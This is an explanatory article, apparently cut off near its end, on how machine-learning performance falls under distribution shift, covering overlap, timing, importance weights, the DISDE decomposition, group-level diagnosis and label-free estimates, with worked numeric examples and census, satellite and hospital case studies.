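# How model performance changes when deployment data differ from training data: the effects of partial overlap and of when the shift happens

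## What overlap and timing mean, and how a performance change is calculated

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. When it occurs, the model usually makes more mistakes. A tumour detector trained on one hospital's tissue slides may do badly on another's, and a model fitted to loan applicants from ten years ago may make less accurate predictions for this year's. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a sepsis warning model from the company Epic that hundreds of US hospitals use. Outside researchers found that it performed "substantially worse" than Epic had claimed.

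The measured fall in performance depends on overlap, timing and the choice of baseline. The data before and after the shift usually share some inputs, so part of the model's work remains familiar. If the shift happens late, the model spends most of its deployment on familiar data and has a better average than an identical model whose data shift early. The fall is measured against a baseline, and the two usual baselines can give results that differ by a factor of nearly two.

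### Models, loss and held-out tests

A predictive model is a function that takes an input x (a photograph or a row of census answers, for example) and returns a prediction, such as "cat". To build one, developers collect examples with known right answers, called labels and written y, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match most of those labels. A loss function scores each prediction. The simplest one assigns 0 to a right answer and 1 to a wrong one, so its average over many examples is the error rate.

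The training distribution, P, is the distribution from which the training examples come. It fixes how often each kind of input occurs and how often each label goes with it. The deployment distribution, Q, does the same for the examples that the model meets in use. The performance change is then the average loss under Q minus the average loss under P:

change = E_Q[loss] − E_P[loss]

Neither average should include examples the model trained on. A large model can memorise its training set, which would make its score on any new data look poor by comparison. Evaluators therefore hold back some of the data from P before training and test the model on it to get the in-distribution score. Cai and colleagues use held-out data throughout so that the gap between P and Q does not mix the effect of the shift with the effect of memorisation.

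### Covariate, label and concept shift

Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs occur while the relation between input and label stays the same. (A covariate is an input variable.) *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic data. Over the years the customer base may grow older or richer. If customers of a given age and income still behave as before, only the inputs have shifted.

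In label shift, the labels change in frequency, while the inputs that go with each label stay the same. A clinic sees more influenza in January than in July, but influenza causes much the same cough and fever in both months.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, after a legislature rewrites the tax code, a return that complied with the law last year may no longer comply, even with the same figures.

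Real shifts tend to combine these, and one kind can look like another. *Characterizing Concept Drift* includes an example of a factory that makes two products in equal numbers. At first 10% of each is defective, and then one product's defect rate halves. This is a concept shift, because the chance of a defect has changed for the same input (the type of product). The improved product's share of the defective items falls from a half to a third, and the overall defect rate falls from 10% to 7.5%. An inspector who looked only at the label counts could mistake this for label shift.

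Under covariate shift the old labels are still correct, so developers can repair the model by giving more weight to the old examples that resemble the new data. Under concept shift some of the old labels are no longer correct, and developers usually need new labels or new input variables. The terms are not standardized. One table in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists at least seven names for a change in the relation between input and label, including real concept drift, conditional shift and population drift, and another table gives "concept shift" as a synonym for sudden drift.

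### Support and overlap

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce with non-negligible probability. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) uses support to distinguish two kinds of shift. A shift is in-support if every new input could have come from the training distribution, P. For example, 90% of the cats in the training photographs might be indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, with the pattern reversed in deployment. The model may still fail on the new photographs, because it may have learned to classify animals by the background, such as a sofa or a lawn. A shift is out-of-support if some new inputs could not reasonably have come from P, so the model has to extrapolate. This happens, for example, when all the training photographs were taken during the day and the new ones at night.

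Most natural shifts lie somewhere between these, with some inputs that look familiar and some that do not. Overlap puts a number on this. It is the probability mass that P and Q share,

overlap = Σ min(p(x), q(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x under P and under Q. The sum runs over all inputs, and an integral takes its place when inputs vary continuously. Overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no input in common.

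In an invented example, a garden camera uses a model to tell cats from dogs. Its owner trained the model on pictures taken in daylight and at dusk, and later starts leaving the camera on all night.

| Light | Share under P | Share under Q | Smaller of the two | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Dusk | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 15% |
| Night | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 40% |

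The overlap is the sum of the smaller shares, 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.5. The error rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9% under P and 0.2 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.5 × 40% = 25.5% under Q. The model's error rates on daylight and dusk pictures have not changed, and night pictures account for 20 of the 25.5 percentage points.

Overlap alone does not determine how much performance falls. If the model's error rate on night pictures were only 2%, the overlap would still be 0.5, but the overall error would go down to 6.5%. Overlap also does not measure concept shift, because its formula contains only inputs. If the right answers for dusk pictures changed, so that the model's error on them rose from 15% to 35%, the total error under Q would reach 31.5% with the same overlap.

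There are other ways to define what P and Q have in common. Cai and colleagues use a shared population of inputs to split a performance drop into three terms. They mention min(p, q) as one way to define that population, but prefer one proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). For the garden camera, min(p, q) gives a shared population of 40% daylight and 60% dusk, and their preferred definition gives 47% and 53%. Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions are not very sensitive to the choice.

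### Domain classifiers and importance weights

We know the exact shares in the garden camera example. For a real collection of photographs or medical records, nobody knows p(x) or q(x), and estimating either one directly is very hard when an input consists of thousands of numbers. But many calculations need only the ratio of the two, which a second model can estimate.

A domain classifier is a model trained to tell whether an input came from P or from Q. Its labels cost nothing, since the analyst knows where each input came from. Let π(x) be the probability, according to the classifier, that input x came from Q, and let n_P and n_Q be the numbers of examples from each side in the classifier's training set. By Bayes' rule,

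q(x) / p(x) = (n_P / n_Q) × π(x) / (1 − π(x))

*KMM-CP* (2026) and *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) contain versions of this formula. The first factor corrects for samples of unequal size. If 5,400 of the camera's 9,000 pictures from P and 200 of its 1,000 pictures from Q were taken in daylight, a perfect classifier gives a daylight picture a 3.6% chance of having come from Q. The odds are 200 to 5,400, or 0.037. Multiplying by the first factor, 9, gives one third, which equals 0.2 divided by 0.6. *ODD* (2025) avoids the correction by randomly discarding examples from the larger sample until the two are the same size.

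The ratio q(x)/p(x) is an importance weight, which is an input's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution it was sampled from. Analysts use these weights to make a sample from P stand in for a sample from Q. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces this method to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Under covariate shift, the weights can be estimated using only unlabeled inputs from both distributions, according to *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022).

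Weights cannot make up for missing support. The camera's weights are 1/3 for daylight and 3/4 for dusk, but the weight for night would be 0.5 divided by zero, because the sample from P contains no night pictures. After weighting, the sample is 40% daylight and 60% dusk, which gives an estimated error rate of 11% when the true rate under Q is 25.5%. Much of the theory excludes this case. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, a large part of the literature assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the analyst knows it exactly.

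Weighted estimates become unreliable well before the supports stop overlapping completely. If one training picture in a thousand were taken at night, its weight would be 500, and about half of the estimate from a sample of 1,000 pictures would depend on a single picture. *KMM-CP* warns of this high variance under limited overlap.

A domain classifier's accuracy also gives a quick estimate of the overlap. The best possible classifier assigns each input to the distribution more likely to have produced it, and with equal numbers of inputs from both distributions, its accuracy is 1 − overlap/2. For the garden camera that is 75%, because it assigns every daylight and dusk picture to P and every night picture to Q. Accuracy no better than chance suggests an overlap of 1, and perfect accuracy suggests an overlap of 0. A weak classifier is less accurate than the best possible one, so it makes the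 overlap look larger than it is. Because the true densities are unknown, *ODD* uses the classifier's performance on held-out examples as a proxy for the quality of the overlap estimate.

The classifier's probabilities also have to be calibrated, which means that about 80% of the inputs with a predicted probability of 80% really came from Q. Large neural networks are often overconfident. If the predicted probability is 99% when it should be 90%, the odds are 99 instead of 9, and the importance weight is eleven times too large. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore rescale the outputs of their domain classifier using a separate calibration set. They then count a new input as out-of-support if p(x)/q(x) is below 0.2, meaning it is more than five times as likely under Q as under P. The 0.2 cut-off is a convention, and a different one would change which inputs count as out-of-support.

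### Why the answer depends on the features

Suppose the garden camera's domain classifier receives only whether each picture has the orange cast of dusk, so it can't distinguish daylight from night. The cast is absent from 60% of pictures under P and 70% under Q, and the overlap rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the classifier also receives the date stamp, the overlap falls to 0, because no picture from before the change shares a date with a picture from after it. Adding detail to the input can lower the overlap but never raise it. The overlap between two collections of data therefore depends on the features used to measure it.

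In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained neural networks to identify which of three large collections of web photographs a picture came from. The collections look much alike to people, but a standard network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only about 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. These results might suggest that the three collections differ a great deal in what they depict.

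In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that most of this accuracy comes from resolution. The collections' images originally differ in size, so resizing them all to one format leaves faint interpolation traces that differ between collections. Networks could use these traces even in procedurally generated images with no meaningful content. When the researchers grouped the real images using features from DINOv2, a vision model whose training makes it much less sensitive to such traces, the groups matched the collections at close to chance level.

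I would not read the second result as proof that the contents are the same.

Clustering groups pictures by their strongest similarities, so it puts dogs with dogs whichever collection they come from, and it could miss that one collection has twice as many dogs as another. Liu and He found that the features networks learned when trained to name a picture's collection were also useful for ordinary image classification, so the networks must have learned some of the pictures' content as well as the traces that identify each collection.

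One response is to run the domain classifier on the predictive model's internal representation of each input, as *ODD* does and as Cai and colleagues do for satellite images. The comparison then leaves out differences that don't affect this representation. But if the model wrongly represents two inputs as alike, they will count as overlap even if their correct answers differ.

### Lag, onset, pace and recurrence

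Overlap compares two fixed distributions, so describing when a shift happens requires two other quantities, lag and onset. Lag is the time between the training cutoff, which is the date of the latest training data, and the date of the test data. Researchers with a dated archive can measure the effect of lag by comparing performance across a matrix of training and test periods. Onset is the point during deployment when the distribution begins to change. Lag and onset can vary separately. For example, if a model goes into service 300 days after its training cutoff and onset is on day 20 of deployment, the first changed data arrive at a lag of 320 days.

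Pace is how quickly the new distribution replaces the old one. *Characterizing Concept Drift* defines a change as abrupt if the interval between two stable periods is shorter than a limit that depends on the kind of data. By this definition, a market crash is abrupt, unlike a recession.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) distinguishes two forms of slow change, gradual and incremental. In gradual change, examples from the old and new distributions arrive side by side, and the new ones become steadily more common. The camera's owner might leave it on one night in ten, then one night in five, and finally every night. If f is the fraction of a day's data that comes from the new distribution, the data follow (1 − f)P + fQ, and the error rate of a fixed model rises linearly from 9% to 25.5% as f goes from 0 to 1. In incremental change, the data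 pass through intermediate distributions, as they would if the owner switched the camera off ten minutes later each evening. No such formula covers incremental change, because the intermediate data may include inputs that are rare under both P and Q.

Recurrence is the return of an earlier distribution, as happens with the seasons. *Characterizing Concept Drift* also gives the example of a phone app that people use one way at home and another way at work. When distributions recur, performance does not necessarily fall steadily as lag increases. A model trained on last winter's data may perform better this winter than one trained on data from July.

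For the same model and the same shift, onset alone can change the headline score substantially. Suppose the camera runs for 100 days, takes the same number of pictures each day, and the data switch from P to Q all at once. If the switch comes after day 20, the model's error is 9% for 20 days and 25.5% for 80 days, so its mean error is 22.2%. If the switch comes after day 80, the mean error is 12.3%.

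Mean error over the whole deployment also does not show how quickly the data shift or whether the shift recurs. Seeing either requires a curve of error over time. The mean is 18.9% whether the mixture moves steadily from P to Q between day 20 and day 60 or switches abruptly on day 40. Forty days of Q give a mean of 15.6% whether they come in one block at the end or in scattered weeks.

### Two baselines for the same fall

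On the garden camera, error rises by 16.5 percentage points, from 9% to 25.5%. This figure compares the model's performance under Q with its own in-distribution score, so it measures how much worse the model does than people would expect from its test results. It does not measure how much of the loss comes from training on the wrong data, because night pictures may be hard for any model.

To find that out, evaluators need a reference model (some papers call it an oracle), which is trained on data from Q to show what score is attainable there. Suppose the reference model matches the old model on daylight and dusk and has a 30% error rate at night. Its error under Q is 20.5%, so better training data would remove only 5 of the 16.5 points, and the other 11.5 come from harder pictures. If its error rate at night is 10% instead, its error under Q is 10.5%, and better training data would remove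 15 points.

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, reports both comparisons for the task of finding wheat heads in photographs of fields. A detector trained on European fields scored 77.1% on held-out European pictures and 51.2% on pictures from North America and Australia, a fall of 25.9 points. For the second comparison, the training set of a reference model included half of the pictures from the new regions. On the other half, the reference model scored 63.3% and the European model 49.6%, a gap of 13.7 points. On these figures, close to half of the original fall would have remained even with training data from the new regions.

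The averages hide large differences between sites. On one set of pictures from Maricopa in the United States, the European detector scored 16.0%, but the reference model scored only 34.7%, so those fields were hard for both. On pictures from Saskatoon in Canada, the European detector scored 77.1% and the reference model 78.3%, so the shift lowered the score by only 1.2 percentage points.

A reference model needs a good supply of labelled data from Q, which deployments often lack. *WILDS* therefore uses reference models trained on a mixture of P and Q, and these may do less well on Q than a model trained on Q alone. In its tumour-detection dataset, a model trained on slides from three hospitals scored 93.2% on held-out image patches from those hospitals and 70.3% at a new one. Moving a single slide from the new hospital into the training set raised accuracy on that hospital's nine other slides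 from 71.0% to 82.9%. This gain is evidence that the shift, rather than harder tissue alone, caused much of the fall, but with so little data from Q, the 82.9% probably understates what a model could reach there. Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points for the 82.9% figure.

Comparing a model only with its own in-distribution score can also understate the harm from a shift. If Q is easier than P, the model's score may hold steady or improve after the shift, even though a reference model would do far better on the same inputs.

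## An employment model used in another state and on other age groups

Cai and colleagues trained a model on 2018 census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of held-out West Virginians but only 61% of people in Maryland. A team that wanted to use the model in Maryland could retrain it with more weight on the West Virginians who resemble Marylanders, look for a useful variable missing from the data, or pay for a new survey in Maryland. These remedies differ greatly in cost, and the team couldn't tell from the nine-point drop alone which would work.

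Cai and colleagues devised DIstribution Shift DEcomposition (DISDE) to help developers choose a remedy. It divides a change in average loss into three terms, each of which suggests a different remedy when it is large.

### The three terms

An analyst can check whether an input has become harder for the model only if both P and Q produce that input. DISDE therefore uses a shared distribution, S, with

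s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The density of S is large where P and Q both have high density, and zero where either has zero density. S is an imaginary population used only to make the comparison fair, so nobody can collect data from it.

Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x when the answers follow P, and R_Q(x) its average loss on the same input when the answers follow Q. Then

change = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

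The two averages over S cancel, so the sum always equals the total change.

The first bracket is the familiar-input term. It moves the mix of inputs from P to S and keeps the old answers, so it is large if Q has more of the inputs that the model already predicted poorly in training. The middle bracket is the concept-shift term, which keeps the inputs at S and replaces the old answers with the new ones. The last bracket is the unfamiliar-input term. It moves the inputs from S to Q and is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

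For the garden camera, where night pictures appeared only after training, S is 47% daylight and 53% dusk. The model's error rates of 5% on daylight pictures and 15% on dusk pictures average 10.3% over S, compared with 9% under P and 25.5% under Q. The second row of this table gives the results if the correct answers for dusk pictures also change, so that the model's error on them under Q is 25%.

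| Error on dusk pictures under Q | Familiar-input term | Concept-shift term | Unfamiliar-input term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.3 | 0 | 15.2 | 16.5 |
| 25% | 1.3 | 5.3 | 12.8 | 19.5 |

(The terms are in percentage points, and rounding accounts for the 0.1 discrepancy in the second row.)

Dusk pictures are 30% of the deployment data and their error rises by 10 points, so the change at dusk adds 3 points to the total error. The concept-shift term is larger, at 5.3 points, because dusk pictures are 53% of S. The unfamiliar-input term falls to compensate, although nothing about the night pictures has changed. The concept-shift term therefore measures how much the new answers raise error on shared inputs, not how much error they add in deployment.

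### The weights and the algorithm

Because there is no sample from S, the analyst makes one by reweighting the samples from P and Q. With equal numbers from each, an example from P gets a weight proportional to q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is the probability a perfect domain classifier would give that the example came from Q. An example from Q is weighted by the probability that it came from P, p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Examples get the most weight when the classifier gets their origin wrong or can't determine it.

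A daylight picture from P gets a weight of 0.25, and a dusk picture gets 0.43. A night picture from Q gets 0, which removes it from the shared population. These weights never exceed 1, unlike the ratio q(x)/p(x). The rare night picture with an importance weight of 500 in the earlier example would get a weight of 0.998, about four times that of a daylight picture.

The whole procedure takes five steps:

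1. Compute the model's average loss on held-out examples from P and on labelled examples from Q.
2. Train a domain classifier on the inputs from both samples.
3. Convert its probabilities π(x) into weights. If a fraction α of the pooled examples comes from Q, the weight is π / ((1 − α)π + α(1 − π)) for an example from P. For one from Q, 1 − π replaces the π on top.
4. Take the weighted average loss of each sample, dividing by the sum of its weights. The sample from P gives E_S[R_P] and the sample from Q gives E_S[R_Q].
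5. Subtract each of the four averages from the next.

The classifier, like the predictive model, must not score examples it was trained on. In the census experiments, Cai and colleagues therefore split the data into three parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other two. They estimated the uncertainty of each term by repeating the calculation on 500 random resamples of the data.

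### From West Virginia to Maryland

For the model trained on West Virginia data and applied to Maryland, the concept-shift term was 6.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1. The familiar-input term was 0.8 points and the unfamiliar-input term 1.4, and neither was clearly different from zero. On these figures, reweighting the West Virginia data would have helped little.

Cai and colleagues had created much of this concept shift themselves by leaving educational attainment out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment. For example, suppose that in both states 80% of graduates and 60% of other people have jobs, but graduates make up 20% of one population and 40% of the other. Without the education column, people who look identical in the data have a 64% employment rate in one state and 68% in the other. Adding the column turns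 this concept shift into a covariate shift, because the relation between inputs and answers is then the same in both states and only the share of graduates differs.

The researchers then added education and trained a new model, still using only West Virginians. It reached 70% in Maryland. The researchers knew the right answer in this test, and DISDE's result matched it. In a real deployment, the analyst would know only that the concept-shift term was large and would have to guess which variable was missing, or whether any available variable would help.

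### Too few older people, or none

Cai and colleagues ran two further experiments that imitated a survey that reaches too many young people, perhaps because it took place near a college. They trained one model only on people aged 25 or under, and the other on people of all ages but with young people overrepresented. They tested both models on the general population.

| | Only people aged 25 or under | People aged 25 or under over-represented |
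|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the general population | 66% | 69% |
| Familiar-input term | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Concept-shift term | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Unfamiliar-input term | 17.2 | 5.2 |
| Remedy | Sample people of all ages | Reweight the existing data |
| Accuracy after the remedy | 73% | 80% |

People aged 25 or under are easy to classify because most are still studying. Older people's employment depends on many other factors, and a model trained without anyone over 25 cannot learn how those factors affect it. Reweighting cannot help, because the sample contains no older people to give more weight to. To decide whom to survey, the researchers identified the input that the domain classifier relied on most, which was age.

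When older people are underrepresented in the training sample but not absent, the sample already contains the information needed to retrain the model. If people over 25 make up 20% of the training sample and 70% of the population, importance weighting multiplies each older person's loss by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and each younger person's by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so each group's errors count in proportion to its share of the population. Retraining with these weights requires no new training labels, and it raised accuracy by 11 points.

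The terms distinguish the two cases less clearly than the remedies do. Cai and colleagues associate a large unfamiliar-input term with collecting new data, but in the second experiment that term was still the largest, and reweighting worked. This can happen because of how S is defined. With the invented shares above, S is about 42% older people, so the familiar-input term covers the move from 20% to 42%, and the unfamiliar-input term covers the longer move from 42% to 70%, even though both distributions include older people. To find out whether reweighting is possible, an analyst should check directly whether the training data contain enough of the under-represented group.

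The 80% is also surprisingly high, because it exceeds both the roughly 76% that the original model scored on its own training distribution (69% plus the three terms) and the 73% from the other experiment on the general population. The employment model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and each tree made at most two successive splits. A model this simple may be unusually sensitive to its mix of training examples, and a more flexible one might gain less from reweighting.

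### A satellite-image model with aligned features

In their satellite-image test, Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to the internal features of a model that identifies how people use land or a building. The training images date from before 2013 and the deployment images from 2016 or later, and the two sets have different proportions of images from each region.

They compared an ordinary model with one trained as a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). DANN uses labelled images from P and unlabelled images from Q. The network learns to classify land use while producing features that a domain classifier can't use to tell the two sets apart. The reasoning is that if the features reaching the final layer are the same for P and Q, a rule learned on P should work on Q.

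Yet DANN was no more accurate than the ordinary model on the later images. The ordinary model lost 7.4 points of accuracy to changes in the features (2.8 from familiar features and 4.6 from unfamiliar ones) and almost none to concept shift. DANN aligned the features as intended, which reduced the loss from feature changes to 1.7 points. But the same features now went with different answers in the training images and the later ones, and the loss from concept shift rose to 5.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4.

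This can happen whenever label frequencies differ between the two datasets. Suppose farms appear in 30% of the early images and 10% of the late ones, and the network's features separate farms perfectly in the early set. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, 30% of the late images must also have farm-like features. At least two thirds of those images show something else, and the model will call them farms. Cai and colleagues did not establish that this mechanism caused their result, but the result shows why low domain-classifier accuracy on a model's features does not prove that the model has adapted.

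### How much depends on the choice of S

The terms change with the definition of the shared distribution, as these results for the garden camera with unchanged answers show:

| Shared distribution | Familiar-input term | Concept-shift term | Unfamiliar-input term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to pq/(p + q) | 1.3 | 0 | 15.2 |
| Proportional to min(p, q) | 2.0 | 0 | 14.5 |
| Proportional to p + q, where neither density is under a fifth of the other | 0.7 | 0 | 15.8 |
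| The same, with a half in place of a fifth | 6.0 | 0 | 10.5 |

The last definition discards the daylight pictures, because they are three times as common under P as under Q, and keeps only the dusk pictures. Cai and colleagues repeated their census experiments with definitions of all three kinds. The first two kinds gave similar results, but the results from the third, which uses a cut-off, depended on where they set it, and they advise against using one.

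They also caution that the division between the two input terms may not be meaningful. Both terms depend on S, and they use different answers. The familiar-input term uses P's labels, and the unfamiliar-input term uses Q's. It is often safer to add the two terms and compare the sum with the concept-shift term, although that comparison can also change with S when the concept has changed. In the camera example with a 25% error at dusk, the concept-shift term is 5.3 points with the preferred definition and 6 with min(p, q).

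DISDE requires a labeled sample from Q. It needs fewer labels than training a new model would, but without any labels from Q the analyst cannot compute even the total drop (the next section covers estimates that don't need them). DISDE also handles only losses that are averages over individual examples, so it does not apply directly to the error rate of the worst-off group.

### Which variables caused the drop

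The Maryland analyst found a large concept-shift term but had to guess which variable was missing. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to narrow the search by scoring individual variables.

The method first divides the inputs into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and other variables, such as diagnoses. It then replaces the training distribution with the deployment distribution in three steps, first for the baseline variables, then for the other inputs given the baseline variables, and finally for the outcome given all the inputs. The change in loss at each step is that part's contribution to the total change. The method does not use an intermediate distribution shared by the training and deployment data.

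The method scores sets of variables first, then single variables. For each set, it calculates how the model's loss would have changed for each kind of person if only those variables had shifted. The set's score is the proportion of the variation in the actual changes that this hypothetical shift explains, much like R² in regression. A single variable's score is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages what the variable adds to every possible set of the others. The method provides confidence intervals for the scores and does not require a full diagram of which variables cause which.

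Feng and colleagues tested the new method on a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The model was trained on a hospital's general patients, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 53% on patients with heart failure. Most of the fall came from covariate shift. Comparing the two groups' averages helped little, because nearly every variable differed significantly. The new method gave high scores to only two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since over 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to tell which diagnosis mattered more.

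In a second case, a neural network that predicted whether people had public health insurance scored 84% in Nebraska, where it was trained, and 66% in Louisiana. A change in the relation between inputs and outcome accounted for most of the drop, and annual income was by far the most important variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may be the reason, because the same income buys different things in the two states. That is a reasonable guess, but the scores can't confirm it because they only show where the relation changed, not what caused the change.

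### Which people the drop affects

A two-point drop in a model's accuracy, from 85% at one hospital to 83% at another, could come from a much larger drop among a small group of patients. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) introduced SHIFT, a method to look for such groups.

The analyst first decides how small a group is worth finding and how large a drop in performance is tolerable. SHIFT then tests whether performance has dropped by more than that amount in any group above the chosen size, with separate tests for covariate shift and concept shift. It uses one part of the data to find a candidate group and the rest to test it. Without this split, a search through thousands of possible groups would almost always find one where the model had done badly by chance.

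If a test finds such a group, a second stage looks for a small set of variables whose shift could explain the loss. Unlike the test, this stage keeps a set on the list of possible explanations unless the data contradict it, so a small sample may leave several wrong explanations on the list. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the list as leads for a human expert to check.

In the hospital example, a readmission model lost 6.1 points of accuracy on average when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. SHIFT found a group, 42% of the new patients, for whom accuracy fell by 15.4 points. The leading explanation for both kinds of shift was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers discovered that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the difference, the test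 for covariate shift no longer found a group with a significant loss. A team that had gone straight to reweighting or collecting new labels could have spent a lot of money adapting its model to a data-processing error.

Singh and colleagues also studied insurance predictions in Nebraska and Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average and by 19.4 points in a group that made up half of the Louisiana data. SHIFT identified demographic variables as an explanation, whereas Feng and colleagues had identified income. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Feng and colleagues had included age, sex and race among the baseline variables, which their method does not score, so it could not have identified them instead of income.

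Singh and colleagues also used the Louisiana case to test whether a diagnosis leads to a better repair. They compared full retraining with a targeted update, which changed the model only for the affected group and only in its use of demographic variables. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen insured person above a randomly chosen uninsured one.

| Model | AUC, everyone in Louisiana | AUC, group where the original model did badly | AUC, group that full retraining harmed |
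|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% | 59.0% | not reported |
| Full retraining | 73.0% | 67.3% | 41.8% |
| Targeted update | 74.8% | 67.7% | 66.4% |

The overall advantage of the targeted update is small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (71.0 to 75.0 for full retraining and 72.8 to 76.8 for the targeted update). The targeted update may have a more important benefit in the last column, where full retraining seems to have made some people's predictions worse than chance. That group must have been small, though, because the intervals are wide (25 to 59 and 47 to 84).

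SHIFT can also miss harm. In simulations with 8,000 examples from each distribution, it detected a covariate shift confined to one group 94% of the time but a concept shift only 56% of the time. The older general-purpose tests did worse on both, so when any of these methods detects no shift, that is weak evidence that no group has been harmed.

A model retrained for new data may also get worse on the old data. For covariate shift, *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on how far the loss on P can change when a model trained on shifted data replaces the original. The limit has four parts: the gap between training and test performance for each of the two models, how much the models differ, and how far the inputs moved. In experiments on synthetic data and images, the limit closely tracked the actual loss of performance. This makes it useful for ranking candidate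 replacements, but it does not give the size of the change.

### Inputs with no counterpart in training

Feng and colleagues dropped the shared distribution, so their calculation needs the model's loss on Q's inputs with P's answers. The data can supply this only where P has examples, so their guarantees assume that q(x)/p(x) has an upper limit. Heart-failure patients presumably meet this condition, because a hospital's general patients include some with heart failure. The condition fails for the garden camera's night pictures, and for people over 25 when the training data contain none.

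Ignoring the condition can produce a false diagnosis. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) proposes a procedure for lenders whose models have become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. The procedure first tests whether a change in the composition of the borrowers explains the decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to deterioration of the model, interpreted as concept shift. For the garden camera, importance weights give an estimated error 14.5 points below the true error. An analyst who used them for the covariate step would attribute that whole gap to concept shift, even though none of the right answers had changed.

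DISDE avoids this mistake by putting the loss on night pictures in the unfamiliar-input term. But if the right answers for those pictures had also changed, DISDE would include that effect in the same term, because P has no night pictures to compare them with.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual definition of concept shift has no fixed value in this situation, since it depends on answers that P doesn't define. Their proposed definition pairs inputs from P with nearby inputs from Q using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. An added term makes the pairing unique. The concept shift is then the average difference between paired answers, which has a definite value even if P and Q have no inputs in common.

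This solves the mathematical problem but changes what the number measures. If the training data stop at age 25, the method has to pair some 25-year-olds with 40-year-olds. If half of the younger group and 80% of the older group have jobs, each such pair adds 0.3 to the measured concept shift, even when the relation between age and employment is the same in both populations. An analyst therefore can't use the measure to determine whether the old labels are still correct. Chen and Xia combine it with a measure of how far the inputs moved to calculate an upper limit on the loss under Q. That limit also assumes that the model's output changes gradually with its input, but the output of a random forest, like the one in the census experiments, changes in jumps.

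## Estimating the drop before labels arrive

DISDE needs labelled examples from the deployment distribution, Q, but many teams have none when they need them. A lender, for example, learns whether a borrower will repay only after months or years, and some labels never arrive. These teams do have the model, labelled examples from the training distribution, P, and unlabelled inputs from Q.

Many teams rely on alarms that go off when the inputs change (see the hospital cases below). In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) argue that such changes often have little effect on performance, and that an alarm doesn't show whether performance has improved or worsened, or by how much. An estimate of the error rate under Q, or an upper limit on it, would be more useful.

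### Why the inputs are not enough

Suppose an input x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the training data follow the rule y = x, and the model has learned that rule perfectly. Two deployments could then supply exactly the same inputs:

- In deployment A, y = x, and the model's error is 0%.
- In deployment B, y = 1 − x, and the model's error is 100%.

Deployment B is a pure concept shift. Any calculation that uses only the old data and the new inputs must return the same estimate for A and B, so that estimate will be wrong by at least 50 points for one of them. More unlabelled data would not help. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, make the same argument for inputs of any kind.

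Estimates made without labels therefore always depend on an assumption about the missing labels, as *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) also notes. The most common assumption is covariate shift, but it does not help with inputs that have no counterpart in the training data, such as the garden camera's night pictures.

### A second model that disagrees with the first

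Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, deal with such inputs using DIS2, a method that trains a second classifier, called the critic, to agree with the model on inputs from P and disagree with it on inputs from Q. If a simple critic can do both, the training data don't determine the correct labels on Q, and the model may be making many mistakes there. The model is probably doing well on Q if every simple critic that agrees with it on P also agrees with it on Q.

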